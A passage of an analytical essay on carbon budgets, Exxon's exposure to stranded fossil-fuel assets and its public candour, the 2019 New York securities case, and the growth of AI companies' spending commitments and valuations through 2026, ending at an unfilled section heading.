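Warming depends roughly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a limit on the total. Scientists call what is left a carbon budget. In *Unburnable Carbon* (2011), the research group Carbon Tracker compared this budget with the coal, oil and gas that companies and governments were already counting as assets. The calculation needs only a few steps, with all amounts in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide:

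1. The Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, calculated that the world could emit 886 between 2000 and 2050 and keep the chance of passing 2 °C to 20 per cent.
2. In the first decade the world emitted 282 from fossil fuels and 39 from changes in land use. That left 886 − 321 = 565.
3. Burning all proven reserves would release 2,795.
4. Since 565 ÷ 2,795 is about 0.2, only a fifth of the reserves could be burned by 2050.
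5. The 100 largest listed coal companies and the 100 largest listed oil and gas companies held reserves worth 745 of emissions. A fifth of that is 149, so the other 596 would have to stay in the ground.

Under the energy forecasts of the time, the world would use up the 565-gigaton carbon budget in about 16 years. Listed oil and gas companies nevertheless had capital budgets of $798 billion in 2010, part of which paid for finding and developing more reserves.

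The last step assumes that all owners must leave the same share of their reserves unburned, which is unlikely because coal releases more carbon than oil or gas for the energy it provides. *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming to 2 °C* (McGlade and Ekins, 2015) instead used a model of the world's energy system to find the cheapest way to stay within a carbon budget. It accepted a 50 per cent chance of passing 2 °C, which allowed a larger budget of about 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2011 to 2050. According to a summary by the investor network PRI, a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and over 80 per cent of coal reserves would have to stay unused until at least 2050.

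Applying these shares to Carbon Tracker's figures for reserves gives a rough idea of where the unburnable carbon is:

| Fuel | Carbon dioxide in reserves (billion tonnes) | Share left unused | Carbon dioxide left unused (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1,817 | 80% | 1,453 |
| Oil | 615 | 33% | 205 |
| Gas | 363 | 50% | 182 |
| Total | 2,795 | 66% | 1,840 |

Almost four-fifths of the unused carbon is in coal. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground would change the shares only modestly before 2050. Carbon Brief's *Meeting two degree climate target means 80 per cent of world's coal* quotes McGlade and Ekins on this point. They assumed that the technology would be expensive, would not be available until 2025 and would take time to build.

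An individual oil company could be much less exposed than the headline figure of 80 per cent implies. *Science and the stock market* (Griffin, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) applied McGlade and Ekins's regional shares to ExxonMobil's oil reserves at the end of 2013. It found that 17 per cent would be unburnable, partly because US companies' reserves tend to be close to their customers.

### Why the doubt came first

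Exxon's 1988 memo predates Carbon Tracker's calculation by 23 years, so the calculation cannot be why the company expressed doubt in public. But company scientists had come close to the same idea themselves. Supran and colleagues found five company studies from 1982 to 2005 that estimated how much carbon the world could emit between 2015 and 2100 while limiting warming to 2 °C or carbon dioxide to 550 parts per million. The estimates ranged from 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon, close to modern figures. The researchers know of no occasion when the company told investors about this limit.

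A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the company's range corresponds to about 920 to 2,630 billion tonnes of the gas. Burning all known reserves would release 2,795 billion tonnes, more than even the top of the range. But oil and gas account for only about 980 billion tonnes of that, so under most of the range, the world could have burned nearly all its oil and gas if it had given up coal. In 2001 the IPCC reported, as Griffin and colleagues point out, that proven conventional oil and gas reserves held much less carbon than the world could emit even under a strict target of 450 parts per million. An informed oil executive of the time could reasonably have thought that stranding was a problem for coal companies.

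Exxon also stood to lose profit on the oil it could still sell. A carbon tax reduces what a company earns on each barrel, even if it eventually sells them all, and weaker demand lowers the price of every barrel. Fear of losing this profit is therefore a more plausible financial motive for the early doubt than fear of stranded reserves. It isn't a sunk-cost effect, because it concerns future sales.

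Financial exposure alone can't explain the timing either. Exxon depended on oil both in 1977, when its scientists were briefing managers frankly, and in 1988, the year of the memo. The difference may have been the prospect of regulation, since Hansen took his forecasts to Congress in 1988. But one coincidence of dates doesn't prove this, and a general dislike of government intervention could have produced the same strategy. If the threat of regulation did prompt the change, an AI developer might also be candid about danger when no law is likely and become more guarded when legislators start to act.

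### How a forecast becomes a loss

An oil company uses up its main asset by selling it, so investors watch whether it finds enough new oil to replace what it pumps. Carbon Tracker reported in 2011 that Shell had enough reserves for 11.5 years of production and was spending $25 to $27 billion a year to develop more. It also cited an analysis by the Carbon Trust and McKinsey in which more than half of a typical oil and gas company's value came from cash it would earn after the first ten years. Much of the share price therefore depends on demand a decade or more ahead.

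In January 2004 Shell cut its estimate of its reserves by about 20 per cent, and its share price fell by 10 per cent in a week. Carbon Tracker inferred from this that reserves made up about half of the company's value. This inference is rough because investors had also learned that management had overstated the reserves, and some may have sold for that reason.

A lower forecast of demand can reduce an oil field's value much more sharply than it reduces the expected oil price. For example, a hypothetical field will produce 20 million barrels a year for ten years, at a cost of $40 a barrel. If the owner expects a price of $80, the field's forecast earnings are $800 million a year. Those earnings are worth about $4.9 billion today at a discount rate of 10 per cent, which makes later income count for less. If the owner then accepts that climate policy will weaken demand and lowers the price forecast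 to $65, forecast earnings fall to $500 million a year and the field's value falls to $3.1 billion. A 19 per cent cut in the price forecast therefore reduces the field's value by 37.5 per cent.

If a company records the field at $4 billion and nobody would pay more than $3.1 billion for it, the international accounting standard requires an impairment loss of $0.9 billion. Under US rules, which ExxonMobil follows, the company first compares the recorded value with the total cash it expects from the field, before discounting. Here that total is $5 billion, so it would record no loss.

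Management largely produces the forecast used in this impairment test. A company that expects strong demand has nothing to write down, which gives its managers a reason to prefer optimistic forecasts. Accepting that a product is dangerous leads to an impairment only if managers also expect customers or governments to respond to the danger.

### How little share prices moved

Griffin and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate by the bank HSBC that unburnable reserves and lower prices put 40 to 60 per cent of the market value of the 200 largest energy companies at risk. To see whether investors agreed, they looked back to 30 April 2009, when *Nature* published two papers on carbon budgets. According to one, less than half of proven reserves could be burned between 2007 and 2050 if warming was to stay below 2 °C.

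They carried out an event study of 63 of the largest US oil and gas companies, measuring how far share prices moved beyond what the whole market's move explained. They also allowed for changes in the oil price and other news. Over the three days around publication, the shares fell by 1.5 to 2 per cent more than expected. Newspapers took up the idea of unburnable carbon only in 2012 and 2013. The average fall over the three days around those stories was 0.02 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a small further decline followed over the next two weeks.

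The companies lost a total of $23.3 billion, or about 2 per cent of their combined market value. Of this, $16.5 billion followed the *Nature* papers, $5.7 billion followed news of a possible carbon tax in 2011, and $1.2 billion followed the later press stories.

Even the reaction to the *Nature* papers is uncertain, because it rests on a single date during a financial crisis. None of the results was statistically significant in the strictest version of the test, which in effect treats the 63 companies as one observation on each date. Griffin and colleagues also found no fall among 29 US coal companies, although coal holds most of the unburnable carbon. They suggest that investors value coal companies mainly on current production, and that older environmental rules had already lowered these companies' share prices.

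Griffin and colleagues offer several reasons why informed investors might have reacted so little:

- Carbon capture might let companies keep producing, with public help. In Canada, government subsidies were to pay $745 million of the $1.35 billion cost of one project.
- Strict climate policies might be decades away, and a loss that far ahead has little effect on today's price. Governments might also compensate the companies.
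- Oil is difficult to replace. It supplied over 90 per cent of the fuel used in transport, and investors may have expected coal to bear most of the cuts.
- Investors had little information from the companies. A search of the 63 firms' regulatory filings found no mention of unburnable carbon.
- Large institutions own most energy shares and are unlikely to be swayed by alarming press stories.

An investor could accept most of these reasons and still believe everything climate scientists said. The small fall is therefore poor evidence that investors denied the danger. It fits at least as well with investors expecting governments to do little about it. The fall also doesn't measure how much value Exxon would have lost by admitting the danger, because the news came from a scientific journal. A similar statement from the company might have moved its shares more. Griffin and colleagues do not rule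 out that oil shares were overpriced, and note that drastic government action could still cause a large fall.

### ExxonMobil's answer to its shareholders

The shareholder group As You Sow and the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked ExxonMobil, in the resolution *Carbon Asset Risk* (2014), to report on how it would deal with the risk of stranded assets. The company agreed to publish a report if the investors withdrew the resolution, according to Reuters' *Exxon sees little climate change risk to assets* (2014). In that report, *Energy and Carbon*, management wrote that it was confident that "none of our hydrocarbon reserves are now or will become 'stranded'".

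The company expected the world to need 35 per cent more energy in 2040 than in 2010, with renewable sources supplying only about 5 per cent of it. It thought governments were "highly unlikely" to cut emissions enough to limit warming to 2 °C. Modelling cited by the company showed that such cuts would require a carbon price of over $200 a tonne by 2050, and it believed that voters and poor countries would not accept the cost. In its own investment decisions, it assumed that climate policies would cost at most about $80 a tonne. It also calculated that it would produce its proven reserves within 16 years on average, probably before any severe limits.

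The last of these points is a fair reply to Carbon Tracker, since oil sold within 16 years can't be stranded in the 2040s. But ExxonMobil kept adding reserves, and planned to invest $39.8 billion in 2014. Carbon Tracker's *Exxon is business as normal the right strategy* focused on that spending and warned that expensive, high-carbon projects would make the company more vulnerable to climate policy.

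Shareholders could not easily test the company's confidence for themselves. ExxonMobil declined to publish how its reserves would change at lower oil prices, saying that speculative prices might mislead investors and that the figures would help competitors. It did not prepare alternative forecasts of energy demand. It also said that it did not model global temperature, because it could not measure or verify the data needed, although its scientists had been modelling global temperature since the early 1980s.

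*Exxon Warns Global Warming Targets 'Unlikely' to be Met* (Crooks, 2014) reported that the company by this time acknowledged that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was raising temperatures and creating risks. It still rejected the conclusion that would have hurt its share price. Its argument was a forecast about politics, which someone could hold without self-deception. Yet ExxonMobil was not a neutral forecaster, because its decades of stressing scientific doubt in public had probably made strict limits less likely. Similarly, when the head of an AI company calls a pause infeasible, the forecast may be correct, but the company's own conduct can help to make it so.

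### Carney's tragedy of the horizon

In September 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave insurers at Lloyd's of London a different explanation for inaction. *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Carney, 2015) described how central bankers look two or three years ahead when setting interest rates, while those responsible for financial stability look about a decade ahead. The worst effects of climate change will come later than that and fall on future generations, so the present generation has no direct incentive to prevent them, a point he repeated in *A New Horizon* (Carney, 2019). By the time climate change clearly threatens financial stability, it may be too late to limit warming to 2 °C.

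Carney described three risks to the financial system. Floods and storms could destroy property, people harmed by climate change could sue those they held responsible, and a sudden shift to a low-carbon economy could make investors revalue many assets at once. He recommended that companies publish consistent and comparable information about their carbon risks so that investors could adjust gradually.

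Short horizons could explain the reluctance without dishonesty or motivated belief. A banker who owned no oil shares would have the same short horizon as one who owned many, so this explanation competes with the idea that financial exposure causes the reluctance. But it does not fit oil companies' share prices very well. If more than half of the companies' value came from the eleventh year onwards, investors were counting oil sales well over a decade away, yet they gave much less weight to future limits on those sales. Short horizons can't explain that difference, though wishful thinking or realistic doubts that governments would impose the limits could.

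Disclosure was also likely to achieve less than Carney hoped if companies could choose which scenarios to describe. In its *2015 Corporate Citizenship Report*, ExxonMobil repeated that none of its proven reserves would be stranded and said it now expected energy demand to grow by about 25 per cent between 2014 and 2040. Investors still could not see what the reserves would be worth if those expectations were wrong.

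## Fossil fuels since 2015: does financial exposure predict resistance?

Exxon had a lot to lose and played down the danger of climate change, but one case can't show that the prospect of loss was the reason. Testing that requires comparing companies with different amounts at stake, or finding companies with similar stakes that behaved differently. Researchers have tried both since the Paris climate agreement of 2015. A New York court has also examined how ExxonMobil's managers treated climate costs in their internal plans.

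### Owners on both sides of climate policy

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) argues that opposition within countries, from people who would lose money from climate policy, is a larger obstacle than free riding between countries. Political scientists had long treated climate change as a free-riding problem, in which each country hopes that others will pay for cutting emissions. The article groups owners by the kind of asset they hold. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, add to warming and lose value under climate policy. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, lose value as the climate warms. Assets include labour, so a coal miner whose skills are of little use elsewhere also has something to lose.

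The theory describes a loop:

1. Warming, or a policy against it, changes what assets are worth.
2. Owners press for policies that protect their own assets, usually at the expense of the other group.
3. Wealth gives owners political power. They can pay for lobbying, and governments hesitate to damage a large industry even when nobody lobbies.
4. The resulting policy changes the value of assets again, which strengthens one side and weakens the other in the next dispute.

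If one side prevails for long enough, its opponents lose the wealth they need to resist. Otherwise, policy may swing back and forth.

In this theory, resistance depends on how much owners hold and how easily they can move their money elsewhere. An investment fund can sell its oil shares quickly, but an oil company's money is in reserves, drilling technology and refineries that have little other use. This resembles Bénabou's model, in which people who cannot sell have the most reason to ignore bad news. The conflict is fiercest when an asset is central to its owner's livelihood and might lose all its value, a situation Colgan and colleagues call "existential politics".

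The theory also suggests why Exxon's candour could fade while its dependence on oil stayed the same. Until the mid-1990s, according to Colgan and colleagues, owners of fossil assets relied mainly on their importance to the economy. They cast doubt on climate science to keep owners of vulnerable assets from noticing the threat and organising. When demand for climate policy grew in the late 1990s, they began to fight it more actively. On this account, resistance depends on the value of the assets multiplied by the chance that someone will act against them, and that chance can change much faster than the assets do.

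Owners can also change sides. Some carmakers that had resisted climate rules came to support them once they hoped to profit from electric vehicles. A company may also back a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself, or a weak rule that heads off a strict one, which is how Colgan and colleagues interpret Exxon's support for a modest carbon tax. These exceptions are realistic, but they make the theory hard to refute, because any opposition can be explained as protecting assets and any support as changing sides or finding an advantage. A fair test has to measure a company's assets before looking at its position.

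Even in the theory, money does not explain all resistance. Norway is rich in oil but relatively favourable to climate policy. In the Polish town of Bełchatów, a coal mine and its power plants directly employ 8,000 people in a population of 60,000, and residents venerate the patron saint of miners. They might oppose closing the mine even if someone guaranteed their incomes. The theory is also about resistance to policy rather than denial of danger, and an oil executive can accept all of climate science and still lobby against a carbon tax.

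### Ten oil companies compared

Two of the theory's three authors helped to test similar ideas on company data. Green, Hadden and colleagues (2022), in *Transition, hedge, or resist?*, compared what large listed oil companies told investors between 2004 and 2019 with what they did. The 2035 Initiative's *Oil companies aren’t cleaning up their act fast enough on climate*, a policy brief based on the research, gives the details. The researchers analysed 1,747 calls in which managers of the ten largest investor-owned oil companies discussed their business with shareholders and analysts, 16.1 million words in all. To measure conduct, they used six kinds of data:

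- greenhouse gas emissions
- flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at wells
- energy efficiency
- the balance between oil and gas
- commitments to future oil and gas production
- investment deals in low-carbon energy

Investor calls are a better source than advertisements because companies are legally and financially liable for what they tell investors. Paasha Mahdavi, one of the researchers, gave this reason in an interview with the University of California, Santa Barbara (Drake 2021, *A Drop in the Bucket*).

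None of the companies was moving away from fossil fuels. The most ambitious ones, such as Equinor and Shell, hedged by putting some money into wind, solar power or electric vehicles in case climate policy became strict, but kept most of their business in oil and gas. According to Mahdavi, even the most ambitious companies spent less than 0.1 per cent of their revenue on renewables and other low-carbon business. Yet between 2010 and 2018 the large companies' statements became less hostile to climate policy. A friendlier tone on a call was therefore a poor guide to what a company would do. This fits the expectation that financially exposed companies concede general points more readily than they give up revenue.

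None of the ten companies left oil, as the exposure theory predicts, but this is weak evidence for the theory. All ten had enormous fossil assets, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison. A company might stay in oil simply because it is good at finding it and makes money from it.

The differences between the companies are more informative. The 2035 Initiative reports that European companies such as Shell and BP were less opposed to climate policy than Chevron and Exxon, though Italy's Eni and Spain's Repsol were exceptions. Companies with smaller refining businesses had made more progress towards decarbonisation. Refineries are expensive to adapt, so this is the study's closest evidence that resistance grows with financial exposure. The brief attributes the pattern partly to resistance from individual departments, and a refinery manager has more to lose than a colleague in the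 wind business. But the study covers only ten companies, so the pattern may reflect other differences in their strategy or history.

Green and colleagues found more progress among companies that were based in, or sold to, places with stricter environmental rules. If a greater threat to assets simply produced greater resistance, these companies should have changed least. Strict rules evidently also make change more profitable. Mahdavi added the attitudes of investors in a company's home country as another influence. Two companies with similar oil fields can therefore behave differently because their governments and shareholders expect different things.

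Research on lobbying has extended the question beyond oil companies. In *Climate Exposure Drives Firm Political Behavior*, Baehr, Bare and Heddesheimer (2023) expect companies that face higher costs from regulation to lobby against it, and companies with vulnerable property or green products to lobby for it. They estimate each company's exposure from the discussion of climate risks and opportunities on its investor calls. This method is practical for large samples, but if exposed managers avoid talking about a danger, it will underestimate their companies' exposure.

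The amount a company spends on lobbying also does not show whether it supports or opposes regulation. *Environmental Lobbying, Innovation, and the Green Transition* (Kwon, Lowry and Verardo, 2026) presents a method for separating "green" from "brown" lobbying, and treats lobbying and innovation as two tools that companies use to compete during the transition. A company that develops cleaner technology has a reason to want rules that favour that technology, so new investment can create supporters of regulation as well as opponents.

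### Who would lose the money

An oil company's losses fall on whoever owns it. Semieniuk and Holden (2022) traced these losses from 43,439 existing and potential oil and gas production sites to their final owners. They compared two sets of expectations. In the first, governments keep their current policies and the world warms by about 3.5 °C. In the second, the European Union and East Asia carry out their net-zero emissions plans, and warming is about 2 °C. Lower demand then reduces the oil price, making high-cost sites unprofitable.

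The loss of $1.4 trillion is the profit that owners would no longer expect over the next 15 years, discounted at 6 per cent a year. Low-cost producers in the Middle East bear relatively little of it, because their sites stay profitable and they keep selling as demand falls.

The researchers then followed the loss through a network of 1.8 million companies linked by shareholdings. The share borne in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, depends on where along the chain one looks:

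| Where the loss is counted | OECD share |
|---|---|
| Country where the oil or gas lies | 39.2% |
| Country of the oil company's headquarters | 51.7% |
| Country of the company's corporate owners | 57.1% |
| Country of the ultimate owners | 55.5% |

Britain's loss is nine times as large when counted by company headquarters as when counted by the location of the fields. Governments ultimately bear $484 billion, or 34 per cent of the total, most of it outside the OECD. Private owners bear more than half, although some of them cannot be identified from the data. Lenders bear another part, because losses at 239 companies exceed shareholders' equity.

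These results depend on what investors initially believed. If share prices already reflected stricter climate policy, the further loss would be smaller. Semieniuk and Holden tried three other pairs of expectations, and in each, more than 15 per cent of the total loss moved from the countries with the oil and gas to OECD investors.

#### Why spreading the loss can work both ways

Wide ownership may weaken resistance because most people would lose little. In the United States, the wealthiest tenth of households would bear about 82 per cent of the country's loss, yet this would cost them only 0.4 per cent of their net worth. Few people would campaign against climate policy, or persuade themselves that warming was harmless, to save so little. Colgan and colleagues, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, note that scattered owners also find it hard to organise.

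Many investors in fossil fuels also own assets that climate change threatens. A pension fund may hold shares in an oil company and in hotels that rising seas would flood. Such an investor may accept a loss on oil to avoid larger losses elsewhere. In 2017, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 governments in support of the Paris Agreement because they believed that limiting climate change would protect their investments.

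But wide ownership also gives more people, in more countries, a reason to prefer delay. Semieniuk and Holden argue that the financial sector in rich countries has an incentive to accept a slow transition, or even to slow it further, because it earns dividends from oil and gas in the meantime. Pension funds directly own about $90 billion of the potential loss, and asset managers hold more on savers' behalf. A minister who wouldn't defend an oil company might still hesitate to reduce people's pensions. The study shows who would lose but has no data on whether they lobby or vote accordingly.

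Small shareholders don't need to organise to protect their oil profits if the company lobbies for them. According to an estimate cited by Colgan and colleagues, the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. They can do this even if most of their shareholders would accept lower oil profits in exchange for less warming. Hedge fund managers, by contrast, have pressed international oil companies to drop their green commitments and return to more profitable oil and gas. A fund with a big stake in one company has more to gain from this than a saver whose money is spread across many companies.

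When a company sells its fossil fuel assets, the buyer takes on the reason to resist, which Semieniuk and Holden call "ownership leakage". They also point out that the lost revenue, which would have paid workers and suppliers as well as shareholders, is on average four times the lost profit. The people most determined to keep an oil field open may therefore be workers who own no share of it.

### What the New York court decided about ExxonMobil

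ExxonMobil told shareholders in 2014 that none of its reserves would become stranded. New York's attorney general began investigating the company in 2015 and sued it in October 2018, according to White & Case's *Trial Concludes Exxon New York Climate Change Investor Fraud Case* (2019). The suit was the first in the US to reach trial over how a company manages and discloses climate risks. The federal securities regulator opened its own investigation of ExxonMobil's annual filings and dropped it without requiring any correction.

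The New York case concerned two different costs that ExxonMobil used in its planning. The first, a "proxy cost of carbon", represented every climate policy that governments might adopt. ExxonMobil used it to forecast energy demand and, from that, the price of oil. The company published this figure, which approached $60 a tonne in richer countries by 2030 and $80 by 2040. The second, a greenhouse gas cost, represented what a particular project would pay for its own emissions. It was generally lower, and the company did not publish the amounts. Planners could also apply local rules instead, as they did in the Canadian province of Alberta, which taxed only part of a project's emissions.

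The attorney general argued that ExxonMobil had led investors to think that it applied the higher, published cost to its projects. If so, using the lower cost made those projects look safer from climate policy than investors had reason to expect. Judge Barry Ostrager of the Supreme Court, New York County, rejected the claim in December 2019 after a twelve-day trial without a jury. His judgment, *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019), held that the two costs served different purposes and that the company's statements about them had not misled investors.

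The judge also held that any misstatement would not have been important enough to affect a reasonable shareholder's decision, and so would not have been legally material. The attorney general produced no investor who claimed to have been misled. The one share analyst whose evidence the state used had read the 2014 reports about a year after they came out and did not recall learning anything new from them. New York's securities law did not even require the state to prove that ExxonMobil had intended to deceive anyone. Near the end of the trial, the state withdrew two other fraud claims that would have required such proof.

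#### The single disputed write-down

The accusation that ExxonMobil had refused to write down its assets was a small part of the trial. Under US accounting rules, a company tests an asset for impairment only after a "trigger", an event suggesting that the asset may have lost value. After a four-year review, the attorney general and an expert witness named one asset that they thought ExxonMobil should have written down in 2015, a facility in Mobile Bay, on the Gulf of Mexico. The expert argued that the impairment test showed a loss once it included future greenhouse gas costs.

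ExxonMobil and its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had found no trigger for an impairment test in 2015. The facility paid no greenhouse gas costs that year, and the company expected it to bring in more cash than it spent. In 2016 ExxonMobil included such costs in its test and still found no impairment. It found one in 2017, but the auditor noted that greenhouse gas costs were not a significant assumption in the calculation. The judge found no breach of accounting rules and added that, even on the attorney general's figures, the 2015 loss would have been less than 1 per cent of ExxonMobil's market value.

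The judgment is narrow. Nobody in the case challenged the company's annual filings, so the court had no reason to decide whether the recorded value of its other oil and gas fields was right. The alleged misstatements dated from late 2013 to 2016, so the case did not cover the decades when Exxon stressed doubt about climate science. The judge wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case" and that he did not mean to absolve the company of responsibility for its emissions.

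The judge heard testimony from ten current and former ExxonMobil employees and found all of them truthful. Those who appeared in person swore that they knew of no scheme to mislead investors about climate risk. This is good evidence against a conspiracy among the planners, but much weaker evidence against motivated belief, because an employee who had sincerely come to expect mild climate policies would have given the same answers.

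Another of the state's experts put the higher, published cost into 27 of the company's internal models, and the projects still showed an average annual return of 12.7 per cent. This suggests that planners had little financial reason to avoid the higher cost, although the judge considered the analysis badly flawed and many of the models had never supported an actual investment decision.

The ruling also shows that securities law puts little pressure on companies to discuss distant dangers. In the judge's view, no reasonable investor between 2013 and 2016 would have relied on speculative costs two or three decades away, so a company can be vague about the distant cost of emissions without breaking the law. Yet investors were paying for oil sales more than a decade away.

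### The write-down of 2020

Just over a year after the judgment, ExxonMobil (2021) announced impairments of $19.3 billion after tax for the last quarter of 2020. It said it had removed "less strategic assets" from its development plan, including gas resources in the United States, western Canada and Argentina. ExxonMobil told the securities regulator that it lost $20.1 billion in the quarter, mainly because of these charges. S&P Global (2021) reported that ExxonMobil lost $22.4 billion over the whole year, compared with a profit of $14.3 billion in 2019.

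ExxonMobil attributed the impairments to its choice of projects, not to climate policy. The pandemic had also reduced demand for fuel, and the company had cut its capital spending for 2020 to $21.4 billion, 35 per cent below its original plan. The impairments are therefore weak evidence that the company was belatedly admitting its critics had been right about stranded assets. They also came five years after the alleged impairment at Mobile Bay, in a very different market, so they don't prove that the court was wrong about Mobile Bay.

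The episode does show how much a recorded value depends on management's intentions. The gas was still in the ground, but ExxonMobil had stopped planning to develop it. Until managers make such a decision, outsiders may find it hard to tell a sound plan from wishful thinking. The episode also shows that a company can record a loss even when it is large. But recording a loss is different from admitting a danger, and ExxonMobil could record this one without saying anything new about the dangers of fossil fuels.

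### Paying owners to stop

If owners resist because they fear losses, a government could try to reduce that fear by compensating them. Colgan and colleagues draw a parallel with the end of slavery. Britain's Parliament compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed. For fossil fuels, they suggest that governments could take over the pension liabilities of failing coal companies, nationalise electricity companies or guarantee an income to workers who cannot retrain. Rich countries could also afford to compensate investors. Semieniuk and Holden calculate that covering investors' entire loss on oil and gas would cost most of these countries no more than 1 to 2 per cent of one year's national income.

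However, people may invest because they expect the government to compensate them for losses. Suppose a strict climate law would reduce the value of a new gas field by $100 million, and the field's owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of such a law. The expected loss is $50 million. If the owner also expects the government to refund 80 per cent of any loss, the expected loss falls to $10 million, and a field that looked too risky may now seem worth developing. Semieniuk and Holden, citing Sen and von Schickfus's work on investors' expectations, suggest that oil and gas investors may already expect bailouts. These investors' continued spending could then persuade less careful investors that demand for oil will hold up.

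Such expectations may partly explain why oil shares barely reacted to the idea of unburnable reserves. Many investment treaties also let foreign owners claim damages from a state before an arbitration tribunal. The prospect of such a claim can make a government more reluctant to act, even if it owns no oil.

A promise of payment can also encourage owners to hold out. An owner who expects a better offer later has a reason to refuse today's, and continued resistance may bring that offer. In *Existential Politics*, Green (2025) is sceptical of accommodating fossil fuel owners, arguing that carbon pricing, offsets and net-zero targets already cater to them. Green proposes using international tax, finance and trade rules to constrain them while creating more owners of green assets. This would change the balance of power without buying out fossil fuel owners, who would therefore have strong reason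 to fight the new rules.

Compensation has a mixed effect on candour as well. A company that expects compensation loses less by admitting that its product is dangerous. However, a government might sensibly refuse to pay for anything built after the owner knew of the danger. This rule would discourage reckless investment, but it would also discourage early internal warnings, because a warning would set the date after which anything the company built no longer qualified for compensation.

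## How AI's financial obligations grew and who carries them, 2019 to 2026

Nine cloud companies were on course to spend $957 billion in 2026, much of it on AI, which had attracted little capital in 2019. Listed oil and gas companies had capital budgets of $798 billion in 2010, which is more after adjusting for inflation. The cloud companies would exceed that in 2027 if they spend the more than $1.5 trillion forecast for that year. Beyond money already spent, AI's financial exposure consists of contracts to pay in later years and share prices based on expectations of continued growth.

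### From a nonprofit to Stargate

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing. The nonprofit kept control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The cap was generous, but it limited how much investors could gain from rapid growth. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

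In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on US data centres within four years. In November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion, from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. The commitments were more than 100 times that year's revenue.

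Totals like this mix binding contracts with plans that a company can still change. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure for 2026 to 2030 at $856 billion, but warns that the two figures may not cover the same things. The presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026. It also forecast that OpenAI would use $278 billion more cash than it generated over the period and that partners would finance much of the construction.

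The news site The Information reported in July that OpenAI had over $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments, the best available figure for contracts alone (cited in Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That is less than half of the $1.4 trillion Altman had announced eight months earlier, though the two totals may cover different periods. Critics who quote the $1.4 trillion as money OpenAI cannot avoid spending overstate its exposure.

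### What the cloud companies are spending

The market research firm TrendForce tracks the combined capital expenditure of five US companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four Chinese ones (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). In October 2026 it forecast that they would spend $957 billion that year, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. This was 106 per cent more than in 2025, which implies about $465 billion for that year. TrendForce expected spending to rise a further 60 per cent in 2027. In August it had forecast $886.7 billion for 2026, with nearly 90 per cent coming from the five US companies, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

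These figures cover everything the nine companies build, not only AI. They also overstate the growth in computing capacity, because components have become more expensive, as EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) points out.

In mid-2025 the five US companies were spending 60 per cent of the cash from their operations on capital expenditure, then a record, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the credit rating agency S&P expects all five, as well as SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027. This means that they will invest more cash than their businesses bring in. S&P does not expect a recovery until 2029, and its models generally assume that revenue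 will accelerate and spending growth will slow in 2028.

Lenders and investors have to supply the missing cash in the meantime. Google, for instance, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A company that relies on new loans or share sales has to keep lenders and investors confident, which gives it a financial reason to avoid alarming them. It could slow down without their agreement if it funded the expansion from its own profits.

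### Valuations in 2026

Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and at $965 billion in a later private funding round. The company first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. The shares closed that day at $97.17, giving Anthropic a value of roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

That figure includes shares that do not exist yet, evidently from options, restricted stock units and other rights that could become shares later, some of which belong to employees. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, explains that the company expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the sale, worth about $1.3 trillion at the closing price. Both valuations are legitimate, but comparing one company's higher figure with another's lower one would be misleading.

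SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of nearly $1.75 trillion. It finished its first day at $2.1 trillion and had fallen to about $1.95 trillion by the time of Anthropic's sale. OpenAI was still private. In February it announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and in November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026).

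OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, so investors were valuing the company at 25 times annual revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion equals about $68 billion a year, so its first-day valuation was 26 times annual revenue. These prices make sense only if buyers expect revenue to grow a great deal.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

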